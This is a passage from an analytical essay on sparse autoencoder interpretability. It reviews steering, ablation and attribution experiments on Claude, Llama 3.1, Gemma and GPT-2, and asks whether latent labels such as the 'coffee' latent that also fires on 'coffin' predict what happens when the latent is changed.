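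Another latent was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. Switching it on for code that did no addition made the model respond as if the code added numbers. A latent that merely made certain words more likely could hardly have these effects, because the right output depends on what the particular code would do.

The researchers also ablated latents one at a time. They gave the model the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much each ablation lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects responded to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the researchers used a prompt about the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents still had the largest effects,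 but the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. This fits their labels, since the answer no longer depends on the state.

These are selected cases, and the researchers call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. They also say their work does not show that any feature is useful for safety.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a more practical use that Durmus and others at Anthropic tried later in 2024. Raising a latent labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" lowered the model's score on a standard test of social bias. But intervening on latents with labels about discrimination changed what the model wrote about discrimination without reliably making it more or less biased. These labels identified the subject of the effect but not its direction, which an operator would most need to know.

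### A replication on Llama 3.1

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce the 2024 results with public tools. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the Llama Scope dictionaries, which have about 33,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. Since they had no access to Claude's activations, they had to assume that similar features occur in different models. Following Freiesleben's two conditions, they counted a latent as interpretable only if both its activity and its effects fit the concept.

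At first, intervening on a latent in layer 18 did what its label, "mentions of coffee and related terms", predicted. The latent was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and its activity rose across four sets of sentences increasingly related to coffee. Raising it with a coefficient of 2 changed the model's usual continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. A coefficient of −2 changed the description of a Brazilian product from "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

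Raising latents with more abstract labels also had the predicted effects. Raising a latent for regret and sadness made the model give a melancholy continuation to "The best thing that ever happened to me was". Raising a latent for "would have" and similar phrases filled even an account of photosynthesis with hypothetical statements.

Other labels were wrong. A latent in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". When Ronge and colleagues reduced its activation and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral that ended in "lowered the", the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent labelled as being about Morocco responded to the letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals", and steering with it affected words containing those letters.

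Ronge and colleagues argue that such cases undermine the claim to have found human concepts, and for these two latents they are right. But anyone who had relabelled the coffin latent "words beginning with 'coff'" after seeing its activity could have predicted that lowering it would remove "coffin" and leave "casket" available. The category is real enough to support an intervention, although it is a category of spellings rather than drinks. An operator who trusted the published label would not have expected the intervention to affect text about a funeral.

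A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" has a similar problem, because the label is narrower than the latent's effects. The latent was also active on exposure in photography, and lowering it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about camera settings. An operator who only wanted the model to say less about hazards would have been surprised by this.

Labels also failed to distinguish latents reliably. Layer 18 had five latents with coffee-related labels: coffee in general, coffee-related experiences, café culture, cultural significance, and drinks such as wine and coffee. For each latent, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should activate it strongly. On their adjusted measure of activity, the matching latent ranked first for only two of the five sets of terms, compared with one expected by chance. Three latents in different layers had the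 same label, "references to coffee", but differed in what activated them and in how they changed the output.

Context also affected when latents were active, in ways their labels did not describe. The latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison". The general coffee latent in the same layer responded to coffee words whether or not the surrounding sentence made sense. A latent in layer 17 was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", which suits its label, "topics related to coffee, including its origins". A latent can therefore depend on context and still be labelled accurately, as long as the label includes that dependence.

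A few latents were active in ways that no ordinary label could explain. One labelled "climate change" was active on over 96 per cent of tokens. Others were far more active on the marker that opens every text than on any word. Steering with two of these still produced roughly what their labels suggested, though somewhat erratically.

All this evidence comes from examples picked from about a million latents, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels fail. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern for safety-critical uses of the method. The failures show that one can't trust a label without testing it, though most labels may still be roughly right.

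### Layers and doses

Steering worked best in the middle layers of Llama. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to do little in late ones. A steering coefficient of 2 was enough for the general coffee latent, but some latents needed 10 or more before anything happened. The coefficient's meaning is also unclear, because Ronge and colleagues describe it as multiplying the latent's existing output in the main text but the latent's direction in the appendix. If it multiplies the output, steering has no effect on a latent that is off, because that latent's output is zero.

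Some of the responses to a larger dose look strange. The model continued "My favorite sport is" with baseball. When Ronge and colleagues raised a latent for tennis by 1, it chose soccer, and only at 2 did it choose tennis. They treat this as an unexpected detour, but it could also come from an effect that grows steadily. Suppose each unit of steering lowers baseball's score by 1, raises tennis's by 1.5 and leaves soccer's alone:

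| Coefficient | Baseball | Soccer | Tennis | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | Baseball |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Soccer |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | Tennis |

These numbers are invented, but they show that soccer can be the top answer at intermediate steps even though tennis becomes more likely at every step. To find out whether an effect grows with the dose, experimenters need to record the scores or sample many outputs at each setting, rather than just one.

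A latent for the effects of coffee on health is harder to explain this way. At a coefficient of 5, it changed the model's favourite drink to coffee, but at 6 and 8 the model first named "a simple cup of hot tea". At 8 the model's grammar also began to fail, so Ronge and colleagues suspect the switch to tea was an early sign of the model breaking down.

Ronge and colleagues expected that raising a latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" would make the model mention pigeons. Asked for an example of a bird, the model normally gave a hummingbird. With the latent raised by 2, 5 or 10, it gave the American robin each time. The "airborne topics" part of the label didn't predict this change either, since it fits hummingbirds as well as robins.

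Durmus and others reported that steering coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly affected Claude's score on a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues point out that a latent that did nothing would also leave the score unchanged. Preserving the model's abilities therefore counts in favour of a latent only when the same coefficient also produces the predicted change.

### Comparison with labelled examples

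A fairer assessment compares latents with directions that researchers find by using labelled examples. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) did this in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, using GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task. The prompts vary in the name of the recipient, the repeated name and the order of the two, so the researchers could calculate a vector for every value of each property. For example:

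u(Mary) = average activation when the recipient is Mary − average activation over all prompts

To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, they replaced the activation a with a + u(Anna) − u(Mary). They counted the edit as accurate if the model's next token matched the one it produced when they instead inserted the real activation from a prompt with Anna in Mary's place. This test sets a definite target before the intervention, unlike a prediction such as "writes about coffee".

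For an autoencoder, the edit removed one latent that was active on the original prompt and added one that was active on the target prompt. Such an edit could succeed even if the dictionary had one latent for each combination of recipient, repeated name and order. Swapping latents would then replace the whole activation, and the experimenter would learn nothing about changing the recipient alone.

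Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the rebuilt activation the removed latent accounted for. If an activation is the sum of three perpendicular parts of equal length, one for each property, a latent for the recipient accounts for a third of it, while a latent for the combination of all three accounts for all of it. An edit is good if it is accurate and removes no more of the activation than the supervised edit does.

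Ordinary autoencoders did much worse than the supervised vectors on this test. Gated autoencoders, another design that changes how latents switch on, came close to the supervised results, and TopK autoencoders came especially close. They did best when the researchers chose the latents that would bring the activation nearest to the target. When the researchers instead chose latents whose activity best matched the property they wanted to change, which is closer to relying on a label, the edits compared less well with the supervised results. A dictionary whose directions stayed fixed at their random starting values did much worse, so training clearly contributed to control in this case.

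However, Makelov and colleagues trained the successful dictionaries only on prompts for this task, and let the TopK ones use three latents per activation because they already knew that three properties mattered. Ordinary autoencoders trained on general text did worse still. So latents can support precise edits when the dictionary suits the task, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would not know how to choose such a dictionary.

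The RAVEL test (Huang and others, 2024) applies the same idea to facts. As *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes it, the experimenter copies part of the model's representation of Tokyo into a prompt about Paris, and the model should then change the country it gives but not the language or the continent. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary with nearly fixed directions matched a fully trained one on this kind of edit.

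When an edit uses a large set of latents, its success supports a claim about the set but leaves open whether any one latent has the effect its label predicts. In dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, the procedure that selects latents for editing countries picked 12,900 from a ReLU autoencoder, 3,654 from a Matryoshka one and 2,828 from a TopK one. These cover many cities, so no single edit needs them all.

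Wu and others compared steering methods more broadly in 2025 with a benchmark called AxBench. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, latents proved unreliable for steering and simpler methods often outperformed them. This matters to engineers, who have little reason to use a latent if something simpler works better, but it matters less for whether latents are kinds. A method built for one target can do better on it than a general taxonomy, just as a drug developed by trial and error can work better than one designed from a correct but incomplete account of the disease. Still, if labels described effects accurately, we would expect steering by label to do reasonably well, so the result counts somewhat against the labels.

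### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued in 2025 that researchers had been choosing the wrong latents for steering. They distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect the text it writes in ways people can understand. In their view, latents work well for steering if researchers select them by their effect on the output, and the texts that activate a latent may not predict that effect well.

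The Claude experiments had already given some support to this. On the prompt about Kobe Bryant's state, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects under ablation. The Lakers latent was 70th by activity, and the one for California was 97th. The researchers did much better with attribution, which estimates the effect of switching a latent off without running the model again:

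estimated effect = f × (g · d)

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the difference in score between the two answers changes with each number in the activation. A very active latent can still have an estimate near zero if its direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. Eight of the ten latents with the largest estimates were among the ten with the largest measured effects.

So steering sometimes fails because the experimenter chose the wrong latent. Choosing latents by their effects can improve control, which fits the earlier finding that labels written from a latent's effects predict those effects better. But it also makes a success weaker evidence, because an experimenter who tries enough latents will find some that pass by luck, as with the dead salmon. The experimenter therefore has to test the chosen latents on prompts that weren't used to select them.

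Another problem arises if the latents whose labels describe their inputs well are mostly different from the latents that steer outputs well. A monitor would then watch one set while an operator adjusted another, and neither set would be a single category for both detecting a property and controlling it. Freiesleben's two conditions require the same part of the network to do both.

### Latents for single words

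The simplest labels should be the easiest to test. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to one word and its variants. Such a label implies that ablating the latent should lower the model's score for that word.

One study ablated single-word latents in GPT-2 Small, several of Google's Gemma models, Llama 3.1 8B and a related DeepSeek model, using web text. For comparison, it also ablated other latents from the same dictionary with similar average activity. The tests used seven combinations of model and autoencoder and covered essentially every layer. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating the single-word latents lowered their word's score significantly more than ablating the comparison latents did.

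On average, the prediction from the label held. Cho and colleagues chose the latents by how closely their directions matched the model's vector for a word, which might have guaranteed this result. To check, they compared these latents with others that had similarly close matches, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine cases.

But the effects were often small. For latents that responded to numbers, the word's score fell by 0.522 on average, which cuts its odds against an unaffected word by about 41 per cent. For content nouns, which made up half the sample, the average fall was 0.063, which cuts the odds by about 6 per cent, and only 13 per cent of these latents changed the score by more than 0.1. "Causally necessary" is a strong term for a latent with so little effect. The result supports the weaker claim that such latents usually contribute in the direction their labels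 suggest.

In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in late layers did 13 to 30 times more damage to the word's final score than ablations in early layers, but early ablations disturbed the layers that followed much more. The same label therefore describes different causal roles at the two depths.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the word could still be read from the activation at the layer where they removed the latent. They applied the weights that the model uses to score output tokens to the activation, and checked that the word's rank had no more than doubled. With the Llama Scope dictionaries, 96 to 98 per cent of latents passed this test. With dictionaries for Gemma, the figure was usually 62 to 71 per cent, though it reached 91 per cent for one small model. A high figure suggests that other latents carry the same information, so removing one has little effect.

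Cho and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to how the dictionaries were trained. But in their main comparison the Llama Scope dictionaries describe only Llama-based models, so differences between the models may explain some of it. Comparisons within a single Gemma model are better controlled, but their results conflict. In 627 pairs of latents for the same words, ablating latents from a BatchTopK dictionary had larger effects on later layers than ablating Gemma Scope ones. In a smaller comparison that changed only the activation function, effects were instead larger for JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, than for TopK. Cho and colleagues conclude that something in the training recipe other than the activation function matters, and recommend repeating causal tests whenever one switches dictionaries.

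The dictionaries Ronge and colleagues used also come from the Llama Scope family, so some of the fragility they found may be specific to those dictionaries. A replication with another family could find more fragility or less. If the result does depend on the dictionary, the difficulty of steering with the coffee latent is partly a fact about the dictionary, which is a problem for the view that the category is a kind in the network.

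### One function with many effects

A latent for a word has an obvious target, but other latents may help with an operation whose result depends on the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* describes this difference with two terms from programming. A latent is "value-like" if it is tied to fixed information, such as the country a city is in, and "pointer-like" if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that came after an earlier phrase.

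The researchers looked for pointer-like latents using four tasks in which Gemma 2 2B had to copy, look up, apply a made-up rule or translate. For each task, they selected the latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples, then ablated them together. As a group, these latents clearly matter to the task. In all twelve combinations of task and autoencoder, ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating equally large sets of latents with similar activity. Removing nine latents from a TopK dictionary cut accuracy at the lookup task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, whereas removing nine comparison latents left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

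To see whether each latent had a consistent effect, the researchers removed it in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed:

Δ = scores without the latent − scores with it

They calculated both terms from the autoencoder's reconstruction so that its error would not distort the comparison. Each Δ is a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary, so two of them can be compared by cosine similarity. If removing a latent always lowered "France" and raised its rivals in the same proportions, every pair would have a similarity of 1. If removing it lowered only "apple" in one prompt and only "car" in another, with no other effects, the similarity would be zero.

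Consistent directions were very rare. Of 239 pointer-like cases, 159 fitted none of the defined patterns, 74 had effects scattered over many dimensions, and only three had effects that mostly pointed one way. Of the 10,632 latents selected for countries that had enough data to assess, 25 had a single direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent of the assessed latents, depending on the autoencoder, had effects that stayed within a few dimensions. These results come from one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per latent.

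The result suggests that steering by adding a fixed direction will usually not produce one fixed change in the output, even when the latent has a clear label and a real causal role. But effects that vary with context can still be predictable. If a latent helps to copy the word that followed an earlier phrase, removing it should lower the score for "apple" where the earlier word was "apple" and for "car" where it was "car". The label "copies the word that came next" predicts both effects, even though the two lists of scores have nothing in common.

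Researchers already accept induction heads as a category because they perform the same operation on different content, without requiring every head to promote the same word. To test by the same standard whether a pointer-like latent has a determinate effect, an experimenter would have to use the label and the prompt together to predict which token will become less likely, then score that prediction. The similarity of the Δs measures whether the effect falls on the same words each time, so it is the wrong test of whether the latent performs the same operation.

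### What can be inferred from failure and success

A wrong label is only one possible reason for steering to fail. The latent may be at a layer where changes have little influence, or other components may compensate for a missing one, as the backup name movers do. The intervention may also be ambiguous, as lowering total cholesterol is, so a single failure may show only that the latent lacks its predicted effect in that particular state of the network.

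Fixing a latent at ten times its highest recorded activity puts the model in a state that its training never produced. If a latent's activity normally ranges from 0 to 3 and an experimenter fixes it at 30, the output is weak evidence about what the latent does at 3, whether the model writes nonsense or writes fluently about the right subject. Researchers who dismiss failures at such high values as artefacts can't also treat successes at those values as strong evidence. Ablation usually keeps the model closer to normal conditions, but it can still create combinations that never arise naturally, such as a conversation about espresso with the coffee latent off.

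A success can also come about by a different route from the one the label suggests. The simplest such route runs straight from the latent's direction to the output. If the later layers did nothing, adding c·d would change the score of a word by roughly

c × (u · d)

where u is the list of weights that the model uses to score that word. With c at 10 and u · d at 0.5, the score of "coffee" would rise by 5, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected word by about 148. The model would then name coffee as its favourite drink although no later component had used the latent to process anything about coffee. This is a realistic worry for simple latents. For 89 per cent of the single-word latents that Cho and colleagues checked, the word that most activated the latent was also the word that its direction promoted most. More complicated false routes are possible too, including the dormant pathways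 that misled researchers who swapped activations along a single direction.

An experimenter can distinguish these routes by asking for something that depends on the concept but does not use the word. For instance, after steering towards coffee, they could ask whether the model's favourite drink is usually hot or cold. The answer should change from cold, for a margarita, to hot if the latent carries the concept, but stay the same if it only promotes the word "coffee". The code-error latent in Claude passed a similar test, because lowering it made the model give the output of a corrected program, and no single word would have been right for every program.

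Ronge and colleagues think that how an intervention produces its effect may not matter much for safety. They compare steering to a drug, which regulators can approve without a full account of how it works in the body if trials show what it does to patients. They think researchers should spend less effort on what a latent represents and more on what happens when someone changes it. This is sensible advice for operators who can test every type of situation in which the system will run, but few can. The others need some reason to expect the same effect in situations they have not tested. A drug that works in an unknown way may interact badly with a second drug that was not included in the trial. Similarly, a direction that makes "coffee" less likely by acting on its first four letters may also make "coffin" less likely, and tests that never mention funerals could miss this.
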